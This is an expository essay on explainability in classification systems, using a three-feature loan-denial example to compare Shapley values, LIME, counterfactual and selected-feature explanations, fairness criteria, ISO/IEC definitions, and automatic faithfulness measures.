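# Explainability as a quality of classification systems: what it means, how it is measured, and how it relates to accuracy and fairness

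## What does a classifier do, and what forms can an explanation of it take?

A classifier is a trained model, together with its decision rule, that assigns each case to one or more classes. Banks use classifiers to approve or deny loans, and mail services use them to separate spam from ordinary messages. Explainability is the property of a classifier that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. Writers disagree on the definition. FSI's *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper about financial regulation, treats explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human.

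*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces explainability to the linear regressions of Gauss and Legendre at the start of the nineteenth century, whose weights anyone could read directly. Machine learning practitioners later chose how complex a model should be by testing how well it predicted, and they often ended up with models that predicted well but that nobody could follow. Research on explaining those models began to grow rapidly around 2015.

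### A loan classifier

A lender's classifier might use three yes/no facts about each loan applicant: whether the applicant has high debt (D), missed payments (M) and a short credit history (H). These inputs to the model are called features. The model uses them to compute a denial score between 0 and 1. The classifier then uses a threshold of 0.5 to assign one of two classes, "deny" if the score is above the threshold and "approve" otherwise.

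| Features present | Denial score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | approve |
| D | 0.35 | approve |
| M | 0.15 | approve |
| H | 0.15 | approve |
| D, M | 0.45 | approve |
| D, H | 0.40 | approve |
| M, H | 0.80 | deny |
| D, M, H | 0.90 | deny |

One applicant has all three features, scores 0.90 and is denied. Missed payments and a short history each add only 0.05 to the lowest score on their own, but together they add 0.70. Interactions like this are common in trained models, and they are the main reason there is no single obvious way to say how much each feature mattered.

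### Accuracy, error rates and fairness between groups

ISO/IEC's technical specification *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022) defines accuracy as the number of correctly classified samples divided by the number of all classified samples. A useless classifier can still have high accuracy. If 95 of 100 applicants would repay their loans, a classifier that approves everyone is 95% accurate. Evaluators therefore also report separate rates for each true class. If "repays" is the positive class, the true positive rate is the share of good payers the classifier approves, and the false positive rate is the share of bad payers it approves.

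Suppose the lender now tests the classifier on two groups of 100 people who differ in some protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers approved | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 |
| Bad payers approved | 8 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
| True positive rate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Approval rate | 62% | 48% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 84% |

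Whether this is fair depends on the criterion. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*), requires equal approval rates across groups, and the classifier fails it by 14 percentage points. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, and the classifier meets it exactly. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds and a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only that good payers have the same chance of approval in each group.

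They object to demographic parity for two reasons. First, a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages matched. Second, it rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups repay at different rates. In this example, a perfect classifier would approve 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. A group's approval rate is its share of good payers times the true positive rate, plus its share of bad payers times the false positive rate. When both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the gap in approvals is the difference in their shares of good payers times the difference between the true and false positive rates, or 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.14. The gap closes only if the groups repay equally often or if the classifier approves good and bad payers at the same rate, which would make it useless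 to the lender.

Accuracy can differ between groups even under equalized odds, so Hardt and colleagues go a little too far when they also write that equalized odds makes accuracy equally high in all groups. In the example, the error rates match, but accuracy is 86% in one group and 84% in the other, because the second group has more bad payers and the classifier makes more mistakes on bad payers.

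All these figures depend only on the classifier's decisions, the actual outcomes, and the group each person belongs to. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they don't depend on the features or the form of the model. A lender could report every number in the table without knowing whether debt affects its decisions.

### Dividing the score among the features

An attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. The best-known way to calculate these numbers is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory and divides a joint payoff among players. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's credit is a weighted average of how much profit rises when that person joins each possible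 group of colleagues.

In the loan example, the features correspond to the employees and the denial score to the profit. A feature counts as absent when its answer is "no". An applicant with none of the three features has a denial score of 0.10. Adding all three, one at a time, raises the score to 0.90, and they can be added in six orders.

| Order | D adds | M adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, H | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
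| D, H, M | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| M, D, H | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| M, H, D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| H, D, M | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| H, M, D | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.208 | 0.308 | 0.283 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to 0.80, the difference between 0.10 and 0.90. The usual formula gives the same values without listing orders. For each set S of the other features, it multiplies the rise in score when the feature joins S by |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, where n is the number of features, and then adds the products. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. The Shapley value for debt is therefore 0.25/3 + 0.30/6 + 0.25/6 + 0.10/3 = 0.208.

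*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the popular form of the method, and gave an argument for it. It showed that only one additive attribution has all three of these properties: the numbers add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof is sound, but it assumes agreement on what the score would be with a feature missing. The loan calculation used a fixed baseline of three "no" answers, whereas Lundberg and Lee use the model's average output given the known features. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the starting point becomes the average score, 0.4125, and the attributions become about 0.085 for D, 0.210 for M and 0.192 for H. The ranking stays the same, but debt's share falls by more than half.

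Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this freedom makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice. They trained a linear model on diabetes data that used only three of the ten features. The version based on conditional averages still gave the other seven non-zero attributions, because correlated features share credit. Their preferred version, which uses a fixed baseline, gave those seven zero. But with a fixed baseline, attributions can depend on how a feature is coded. Chen and colleagues describe two linear models that are identical except that "male" is coded as 0 in one and 1 in the other. Against a baseline of all zeros, being male has an attribution of 0 in one model and −10 in the other. A Shapley value therefore means little unless the baseline or averaging method is reported with it.

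Computing the values can also be slow. Three features make eight sets to score, and thirty make more than a billion, so practical tools estimate the values by sampling or use the structure of a particular kind of model to reduce the work.

### Fitting a simple model near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which produces an attribution in another way. LIME makes altered copies of the case being explained and runs the classifier on each one. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the results, counting the copies closer to the original more heavily. The weights in the sum are the explanation. Because LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, it works on any kind of classifier.

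The loan example has only three features, so all eight combinations can be used instead of random copies. Each combination's weight halves with every answer that differs from the applicant's. The best-fitting sum then gives 0.19 to debt, 0.39 to missed payments and 0.36 to short history, with a constant of −0.07. It puts the applicant at 0.88, close to the true 0.90. For someone with none of the three features it predicts −0.07, which is not a possible score. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this kind of failure in exchange for a simple explanation, which they require to match the classifier only near the case being explained.

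The explanation depends on how quickly the weight falls with distance. If it falls to a tenth with each changed answer, the figure for debt drops to 0.13 and the figure for missed payments rises to 0.48, even though the lender's classifier hasn't changed. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME sets such weights by rule of thumb, and they derive the weighting under which the same kind of fit returns Shapley values.

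Even a rough local fit can reveal that a classifier is bad when its accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. In one prediction, "Posting" was among the influential words, though it has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

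### What would have changed the decision

A person denied a loan may care less about how much each input contributed to the score than about how to get the loan. A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change in the input for the classifier to decide otherwise. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant whom a lender rejected at an income of £30,000 but would have accepted at £45,000.

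The score table gives the counterfactuals for the loan applicant. Without the missed payments, the score would be 0.40 and the classifier would approve the loan. Without the short credit history, the score would be 0.45 and the classifier would also approve it. Without the high debt, the score would still be 0.80 and the classifier would deny it. The first two counterfactuals suggest different things to do, since the applicant can wait for the credit history to lengthen but cannot undo a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals because the smallest change may be one the person cannot make. A single counterfactual can also mislead, because an applicant told only about the missed payments will not learn that a longer history would also have led to approval.

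With many features, or features that are not yes/no, finding an input that gets the wanted score requires a search. Wachter and colleagues search for a new input x′ that makes λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) small. Here f is the classifier's score, y′ is the score wanted, d measures the distance from the original input x, and λ is increased until the score is close enough to the target. The result depends heavily on d. They tested the method on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades, looking for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. For one student predicted to be slightly above average, the search with a plain squared distance lowered the earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed the entrance exam score. With a distance scaled to how much each feature normally varies, it left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score from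 39 to 34.

### Which features were enough

The counterfactuals show that removing debt does not reverse the denial, even though debt received 0.208 of the 0.80 in the Shapley calculation, about a quarter. Each row of the table with debt present has the same decision as the matching row without it, so debt never changes this classifier's decision.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines this precisely, using a minimal set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the values of the rest. For the applicant, that set is missed payments and short history. This is a selected-feature explanation because it names features as the reasons without attaching numbers to them. A feature that belongs to no such set is irrelevant, as debt is here. Every such set shares at least one feature with every minimal set of features whose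 change could reverse the decision, which is why missed payments and short history appear in both the selected-feature and counterfactual explanations.

Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP misleading when it gives weight to irrelevant features, and they give more extreme examples than the loan. In one small decision tree, the only feature that could alter the output gets a SHAP score of 0, while an irrelevant one gets −0.5. They propose keeping Shapley's averaging but assigning a value of 1 to a set of features that guarantees the decision and 0 to any other set. In the loan example, this gives missed payments and short history 0.5 each and debt 0.

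For a classifier with a meaningful score, the criticism seems only partly fair. Debt did raise the applicant's score from 0.80 to 0.90, and a risk manager checking the model's estimates would want to know that. The Shapley values of the score would also stay the same if the lender lowered the threshold to 0.42, where debt and missed payments together would be enough for a denial. The mistake is to give the applicant an attribution of the score as an explanation of the decision. An applicant who read debt's Shapley value of 0.208 as "a quarter of the reason I was denied" could pay off the debt and still be denied.

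### Reading the classifier itself

Attributions, LIME fits and counterfactual searches are post-hoc explanations, which are made by analysing a classifier after training. They are the usual choice for opaque classifiers, whose structure a person cannot follow even with full access. An intrinsically interpretable classifier doesn't need this analysis because its own structure can serve as the explanation. The lender's decisions reduce to one rule, which denies applicants who have both missed payments and a short credit history and approves all others. The rule is exact for every applicant, so its faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation represents the classifier's behaviour, is not in question the way a LIME fit's is.

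Molnar and colleagues count linear models, decision trees and decision rules as interpretable, but not when they grow too large, as with a regression with hundreds of features or a deep tree. A readable model can also serve as a post-hoc explanation of another model, as when an analyst trains a short tree to imitate an opaque classifier. Such a model is called a surrogate. LIME's weighted sum is a surrogate that imitates the classifier only around a single case.

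A local explanation concerns one case, and a global explanation concerns the classifier's behaviour across many. This distinction is separate from the one between intrinsic and post-hoc explanations, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out. The applicant's Shapley values are local. For a different applicant with high debt and nothing else, debt would get the full rise of 0.25 and the other features would get zero. The lender's rule is global, though anyone can apply it to a single case.

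Post-hoc methods can be global too. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) reviews, among other tools, the partial dependence plot, which shows the average output as one feature varies. Across the eight kinds of applicant, weighted equally, missed payments raise the denial score by 0.325 on average, short history by 0.30 and high debt by 0.225. The average for missed payments matches no applicant's actual rise, which is 0.05 or 0.10 for people with a long credit history and 0.50 or 0.65 for people with a short one. A related tool, the individual conditional expectation plot, would show this difference because it draws a separate curve for each case.

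## What does it mean to call explainability a quality of a classifier?

The lender's classifier applies one short rule. An analyst at the bank who reads the rule knows why the classifier denied an applicant, but the applicant gets only a letter that says "denied". Whether this classifier is explainable depends on the definition, and published definitions sometimes conflict.

### The ISO/IEC definition

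ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) defines explainability as a property of an AI system that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the ...".

A system can have this property even if nobody has written an explanation. ISO/IEC adds in a note that the methods include ways for people to interpret a system themselves, so it is enough that the analyst can interpret the classifier by reading the rule. A system is also explainable only to a particular audience, so the statement "This classifier is explainable" is incomplete until someone names that audience. The lender's classifier is so far explainable to the analyst but not to the applicant.

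"Behaviour" here covers a single decision, preferences among the possible outcomes, relationships among several decisions, and statistical properties of all the decisions together. In the loan example, these could be the denial of one applicant, the score of 0.90 strongly favouring denial, the fact that two applicants who differ only in debt always get the same decision, and the approval rates of 62% and 48% in the two groups. A person can understand the denial without understanding the approval rates, because no attribution for a single applicant shows why the two groups' rates differ.

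### Rationales and justifications

ISO/IEC uses "reasons" to mean either rationales or justifications. A rationale is the information, or the analysis of it, that the system based its decision on. A justification is information that would be sufficient for choosing the decision, whether or not the system used it.

For the applicant with high debt, missed payments and a short credit history, the rationale is that the classifier computed a score of 0.90 from the three answers and compared it with 0.5. A justification is that missed payments and a short history are enough for a denial. The two are similar here because the facts in the justification also produced most of the score.

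The justification and the rationale differ if the lender switches to a classifier that looks only at postcodes and happens to deny the same applicant. Suppose the lender's written policy is to refuse anyone with missed payments and a short credit history. A loan officer could still cite those two facts as a justification, since they are true of the applicant and sufficient under the policy. But they played no part in the classifier's decision, whose rationale was the postcode. This substitution is easy because the definition doesn't specify whose standard determines whether a justification is sufficient.

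ISO/IEC uses the term behavioural accuracy for how well the outcomes an explanation leads to agree with the system's actual decisions. If the postcode classifier and the written policy agreed on every applicant, the policy would have perfect behavioural accuracy as an explanation of the classifier but would still give the wrong reasons for the classifier's decisions.

Justifications serve one of the objectives in TS 6254, which is to let people who act on a system's decisions defend those actions to others, as a doctor does when announcing a serious diagnosis. Another objective, making sure that a decision "was taken for the right reasons", requires a rationale. Since either a justification or a rationale satisfies the definition, anyone who asks a supplier for an explainable classifier should say which they want.

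ISO/IEC also accepts that an explanation for an end user may put the user's comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. If several inputs influenced the result, the explanation can be limited to those the user can change. For the loan applicant, it would mention the short credit history and perhaps leave out the missed payments. This seems harmless as long as the applicant doesn't mistake the partial explanation for a complete one.

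### Interpretability, transparency and black boxes

Many writers use "interpretability" for the same idea. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined it as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. Their well-known definition is close to ISO/IEC's definition of explainability, but they don't specify which human or limit what is explained to reasons. ISO/IEC acknowledges that some people distinguish between the two words, but it does not. It uses a narrower term, "intrinsic interpretability", for models whose own structure people can follow, such as the lender's rule.

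TS 6254 distinguishes transparency from explainability. A system is transparent if the relevant people receive appropriate information about it, such as its features, performance, limitations, data sources and design choices. A lender could publish all of this without telling a denied applicant why the classifier denied the loan, or explain every denial without disclosing where its training data came from.

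Other authors use "transparency" differently. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat it as insight into a system, and this insight may or may not lead to understanding. They also summarise Zachary Lipton's influential scheme, which defines transparency as a person's ability to comprehend a model's mechanism and gives it three dimensions. Simulatability means that a person can work through the model's entire decision process. Decomposability means that a person can make sense of each of its parts (the inputs, parameters and calculations). Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm's modelling process. A contract for a "transparent classifier" could therefore mean that the supplier must hand over documentation or that it must provide a model people can follow, and the supplier and the customer may interpret the term differently.

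"Black box" is just as ambiguous. ISO/IEC distinguishes between a closed box, where a program can obtain only the outputs, and an opaque box, which lacks intrinsic interpretability. The lender's one-line rule becomes a closed box if the bank offers it only through an online service, but it isn't opaque. A large neural network with published parameters isn't closed, but it is still opaque because disclosure does little to make it interpretable.

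### What has to be understood, and by whom

Software engineers have a more detailed definition. In *Explainable software systems*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022) call a system explainable in an aspect X, for an addressee A in a context C, exactly when there is an explainer E who can give A information that makes A understand X in C. They based the definition on a review of 229 papers and a workshop with six philosophers and psychologists.

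The aspect can be a decision, the relationship between inputs and outputs, the model's parameters, the system's intentions, or its performance, so this definition is broader than ISO/IEC's. The lender might tell a regulator that the classifier is 86% accurate in one group and 84% in the other, and explain why the figures differ. Chazette and colleagues could count that as explaining an aspect of the system. Under TS 6254, the accuracy figures alone would be a matter of transparency, because they describe the system without giving reasons for its behaviour.

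The context matters because the same person may understand an explanation at a desk but not under time pressure. The explainer matters because it may not be part of the software. Chazette and colleagues describe a hospital system that shows its findings to a patient, who can't interpret them until a physician explains them. The general definition allows the physician to be the explainer. However, they concentrate on systems that explain themselves directly, and under that narrower definition the hospital system is explainable only if physicians are its intended audience. The same applies to a lender's system if staff have to explain a chart of Shapley values to each applicant.

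Sokol and Flach put more weight on the recipient. They define explainability as a process in which people reach understanding by reasoning about what they can see of a system, using their background knowledge in a particular setting. Information that a person can't reason with doesn't make a system explainable. They also adopt a distinction from earlier research between functional and structural understanding. Someone who knows that flipping a switch lights the bulb has a functional understanding of the circuit, while structural understanding includes how the current makes the filament glow. A loan applicant may need only functional understanding, such as knowing that a longer credit history would have led to approval. An analyst deciding whether to retrain the classifier needs structural understanding, such as knowing that missed payments and a short credit history interact in the score.

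Explainability can be a property of a classifier even if it happens in people's heads, because many ordinary properties depend on something outside the thing that has them. Solubility is a property of salt, although salt dissolves in water and hardly at all in oil. ISO/IEC's word "enables" fits this reading, since it describes what the system makes possible for a certain audience. However, Sokol and Flach's view rules out a certificate of explainability that names no audience or that rests only on the form of the model.

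### A tree with 5,000 leaves

A decision tree classifies a case through a series of yes/no questions that ends at a leaf, which gives the class. A tree with 5,000 leaves contains 4,999 questions, but if it is well balanced, classifying an applicant takes at most 13 of them, because 12 yes/no questions can separate only 4,096 cases and 13 can separate 8,192. Each decision therefore has a short, exact record, even though the complete tree would fill a book.

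The definitions don't mention such a tree, but applying them to it gives the following results.

| Definition | Verdict on the tree |
|---|---|
| Explainability, ISO/IEC | Yes for one decision, if the audience can follow 13 conditions; for the whole tree, only with further analysis |
| Intrinsic interpretability, ISO/IEC | Doubtful, because each question is readable but the whole is hard to take in |
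| Explainability, Chazette and colleagues | Yes for one decision, once someone or something presents the 13 conditions in terms the addressee understands |
| Simulatability, Lipton | No, because nobody can work through the entire model |
| Decomposability, Lipton | Yes, if every question uses a meaningful feature |
| Algorithmic transparency, Lipton | Yes, for someone who knows how the algorithm grows trees |
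| Explainability, Sokol and Flach | The tree is open to inspection, but how far it is explainable depends on what the recipient comes to understand |

The sharpest conflict is over simulatability. ISO/IEC defines it as people's ability to process the information provided and apply the criteria mentally to get the output. The tree meets this definition if the information provided is the path for one applicant, but it fails Lipton's, which concerns the entire model. Two evaluators could therefore report opposite results for the same tree without either making a mistake.

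A readable path can also mislead. Suppose the lender writes its three-feature classifier as a tree that checks debt first, then missed payments, then credit history. The applicant's path reads "high debt, missed payments, short history, deny". The path correctly records what the tree did, but like the Shapley values, it includes the irrelevant debt. A path with 13 questions can include more irrelevant ones.

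### Degrees, audiences and side effects

A quality attribute is a property, such as reliability or usability, by which people judge a system beyond the function it performs. When a customer demands one, engineers call it a non-functional requirement. Chazette and colleagues put explainability in this category.

Explainability therefore comes in degrees. ISO/IEC and Chazette and colleagues phrase their definitions as yes/no conditions, whereas Sokol and Flach argue for a continuous spectrum of understanding. Evaluators can combine the two views by counting how many people the condition holds for. Suppose eight out of ten loan officers can say correctly why the classifier denied an applicant, but only three out of ten applicants can. The classifier is then more explainable to officers than to applicants, and a new letter that raises the applicants' figure to six makes it more explainable to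 them. Evaluators could also count how many kinds of behaviour people understand, or measure how long they take to understand them.

Different audiences may need different explanations, and making a classifier more explainable to one doesn't always make it more explainable to another. ISO/IEC contrasts a developer, who can modify the system and wants explanations that refer to its inner workings, with a loan applicant, who may find such explanations incomprehensible and wants to know what is within their control. A full table of scores would help the developer of the loan classifier find the interaction between missed payments and short history, but most applicants would be better off with a one-sentence explanation.

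Explainability also affects other qualities, for better and for worse. Chazette and colleagues catalogued 57 qualities that it may influence, many of them both positively and negatively.

| Quality | How explanations can help | How explanations can harm |
|---|---|---|
| User effectiveness | People decide more accurately when they understand a recommendation | People may accept a wrong recommendation |
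| User efficiency | Extra information can shorten a judgement | Reading and analysing it takes time |
| Privacy | Developers can find and remove features correlated with sensitive information | The explanation may itself disclose sensitive information |
| Security | Users understand the real mechanisms and adapt their behaviour | Attackers and people gaming the system learn how it works |
| Maintainability | Information about the system's logic helps maintainers | The explanation component is one more thing to maintain |
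| Trust | Users can see that a system deserves trust | Bad explanations reduce trust even in a system that deserves it |

Explainability only helps some qualities of a system and only harms others. Explanations help with debugging and auditing, but they make a system harder to extend, because a new module may require changes to the explanations too, and they threaten the confidentiality of the model. In the loan example, suppose an applicant learns that missed payments and short history were sufficient for the denial, and that removing either would have reversed it. The applicant can then reconstruct every decision in the lender's table, assuming that an extra mark against someone never helps. The loss of confidentiality may not matter for a rule this simple, but it probably would to a bank that had spent years on its scoring model.

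The catalogue is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how large the effects are, how often they occur, or under what conditions. Chazette and colleagues coded claims from papers published up to March 2020 and illustrated each influence with an example from the literature. Seven software engineers then discussed the list in a workshop and agreed with every direction of influence from the literature that they had not thought of themselves. Whether an effect helps sometimes depends on whose interests count. The catalogue lists persuasiveness as a benefit, since explanations can make people more likely to accept a system's decisions. This is good for a lender that wants fewer complaints but bad for an applicant whom the classifier denied by mistake, and in the applicant's case it is hard to distinguish from the catalogue's entry about people accepting wrong recommendations.

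### Quality or function

Whether explainability is a non-functional requirement is debatable. "The system shall show each denied applicant two changes that would have led to approval" describes something the software does. A tester can check whether the two changes appear on the screen, as with any other function, and generating them takes code, computing time and a budget.

Chazette and colleagues treat such functions as engineers' means of achieving the quality. In their example, a maker of self-driving cars wants passengers to understand the navigation decisions. Its designers turn this goal into features, including an overview of possible routes before departure and prompt notice of any change, accident or delay. Even if all the features work as designed, passengers may remain confused, and the manufacturer will then have missed its goal.

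A classifier can also be explainable without an explanation function. The analyst who reads the lender's rule understands the classifier from its structure alone. Under a purely functional requirement, this classifier would fail for lacking a feature the analyst doesn't need, while one that prints attributions nobody understands would pass. This is a good argument for stating the goal as a quality, but the requirement must also be more specific than "the system shall be explainable", because developers can't work out from that what to build, or testers what to check.

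### Where the quality model for AI systems puts it

Engineers often take their list of qualities from a standard. For AI systems, the relevant standard is 25059, a quality model that ISO/IEC (2023) published partly so that people can check whether their own requirements are complete. Accuracy clearly belongs under "functional correctness", where the standard refers readers to the document on classification performance that defines accuracy. Transparency appears twice, under usability in the model of the product and under satisfaction in the model of the product in use.

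The 2023 ISO/IEC text has no separate entry for explainability. It mentions explainability as something that transparency can assist, and lists it with accountability, privacy, the rule of law and several other concerns in a note to the definition of "societal and ethical risk mitigation". Fairness is treated the same way and appears in the same note.

A second edition is in preparation, and voting on the draft closed in March 2026. The European version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, has a product table with nine characteristics and more than forty sub-characteristics. Environmental sustainability is new, but explainability still appears only in the note, next to fairness. ISO/IEC's web page for the draft lists explainability among the things the standard accounts for, which overstates its place in the draft.

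The omission is hard to defend on the grounds that transparency already covers explainability, because TS 6254, prepared by the same ISO/IEC subcommittee, expressly excludes transparency from explainability. The 2023 standard's examples of transparency information include descriptions of the system's functions, the models and training data, performance benchmarks and logs. A lender could supply all of these, count transparency as covered, and still send the applicant a letter that says only "denied". Anyone who uses the quality model as a checklist has to add explainability separately and specify the audience and the behaviour it concerns.

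## What can be measured about an explanation without asking people?

Definitions of explainability refer to what people understand, so the most direct way to measure it is to test people, which takes time and money. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, people use the explanations in a real task. For example, a lender could check whether loan officers who see explanations catch more mistaken denials. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task, such as predicting a classifier's output from an explanation, and doesn't need experts. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses a property that a computer can calculate, such as the size of a decision tree, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

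Functionally-grounded measures don't require experiments with people, but they often depend on the results of earlier ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend these measures mainly for kinds of model that such experiments have already validated, but also accept them for methods that are not yet mature and where experiments on people would be unethical. For example, experiments must have shown that people understand small decision trees better before the number of leaves on a tree can count as evidence that loan officers will understand it. Faithfulness depends less on such experiments, because a computer can test it by running the classifier.

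### Removing the features that an explanation names

Most automatic tests of faithfulness change the input and compare the classifier's response with what the explanation implies. In the loan example, removing a feature means setting it to "no". If missed payments were a reason for the denial, removing them should lower the denial score.

Two measures are common for selected-feature explanations. Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed them for text classifiers in 2020, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) restates them in general form. Let s(x) be the score for the class the classifier chose, and let R be the set of features in the explanation.

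- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R). A high value means that the score depended on the named features.
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R). A low value means that the named features support the score by themselves.

The applicant with high debt (D), missed payments (M) and a short credit history (H) has a score of 0.90. The measures give these results for every explanation that names one or two features.

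| Features named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only them | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| M | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| H | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| D, M | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| D, H | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| M, H | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Missed payments are a much better single reason than debt on comprehensiveness but a worse one on sufficiency, because debt raises the score noticeably on its own, whereas missed payments do little without a short history. Debt therefore rates higher on sufficiency even though it is the only feature that never changes this classifier's decision.

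Comprehensiveness ranks the pairs incorrectly. An explanation that names missed payments and short history, the two conditions in the lender's rule, scores lower than one that names either of them with debt. Once one of the two conditions is removed, the other adds little to the score, so removing both has less effect than removing one of them and debt. Sufficiency easily identifies the correct pair.

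On both measures, an explanation that names all three features also gets the best possible score, 0.80 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, even though the applicant can't learn from it which features mattered. Evaluators should therefore compare only explanations that name the same number of features.

### Comparing an attribution with the actual change

An attribution makes a more precise claim than a list of features, because its numbers predict how far the score will move. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the error in that prediction and call it infidelity:

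infidelity = average of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a change subtracted from the input, drawn at random from a distribution the evaluator chooses. The product φ·I is the fall in score the attributions predict, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall. With yes/no features, the predicted fall is the sum of the attributions of the features removed. Lower infidelity is better.

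The applicant's Shapley values are 0.208 for debt, 0.308 for missed payments and 0.283 for short history. Removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 0.10, 0.50 and 0.45. The squared differences between the Shapley values and these drops are about 0.012, 0.037 and 0.028, and their average, the infidelity, is about 0.025.

An attribution of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.45 would have no error on this test. But those numbers sum to 1.05, and removing all three features lowers the score by only 0.80. If the evaluator instead gives equal weight to all seven possible removals (three single features, three pairs and the full set), the ranking reverses, with an infidelity of 0.028 for the Shapley values and 0.041 for the alternative, although the classifier and the explanations are unchanged.

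Yeh and colleagues show that several well-known attribution methods each have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. Removing one feature at a time favours attributions that give each feature the effect of removing it alone, while removing sets of features with a particular weighting favours Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise describes the best-scoring attribution as the least-squares fit to whatever changes the evaluator picked. An infidelity score therefore means little without a description of those changes.

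An older measure uses the correlation between the predicted and actual falls in score instead of the squared error. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying every attribution by ten would not change the result. That is acceptable if readers only want to know which features matter more, but not if they will use the numbers to estimate the effect of a change.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tests how well an attribution ranks the features. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for explanations of a model's uncertainty, and the same steps work for explanations of its score. The evaluator sorts the features from highest to lowest attribution, replaces them one by one with a neutral value, and records the score after each replacement. If the ranking is good, the score falls early, so the area under the curve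 is small. An insertion curve starts from an input without the features and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking produces a large area.

The Shapley values rank the applicant's features in this order: missed payments, short history, debt. The table compares this order with one that moves debt ahead of short history. For the areas, each feature takes up a third of the horizontal axis, and straight lines join the points.

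| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, H, D | 0.90, 0.40, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.48 |
| M, D, H | 0.90, 0.40, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.45, 0.90 | 0.37 |

The order that puts debt second scores better on deletion, for the same reason that it did on comprehensiveness. Once the missed payments are removed, a short history contributes only 0.05 and debt contributes 0.25. The Shapley order scores better on insertion because it adds both interacting features early.

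The curves also don't reflect the size of the attributions. An explanation that gave missed payments 0.79 and the other features almost nothing would have the same curves as the Shapley values if it kept the features in the same order, but it would have a different infidelity score.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Setting a feature to "no" in the loan example always produces a possible applicant, because all eight combinations can occur. With real classifiers, removing a feature usually produces an unrealistic input. If a mortgage classifier uses income, property price and loan size, replacing an income of £90,000 with zero but keeping a £300,000 loan gives an applicant unlike anyone in the lender's records. Deleting the important words from a sentence leaves a string that nobody would write, and covering part of a photograph with a grey square adds an object that was not in the scene.

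Training adjusts a classifier to do well on cases like those in the training data. Its scores on very different inputs are a by-product, and no one has checked them against outcomes. If the classifier's score falls sharply when features are removed, it may have lost information it relied on, or it may be reacting to a strange input. Measures based on removing features don't distinguish between these cases, so an explanation can rate well by picking out the features whose removal produces the oddest inputs.

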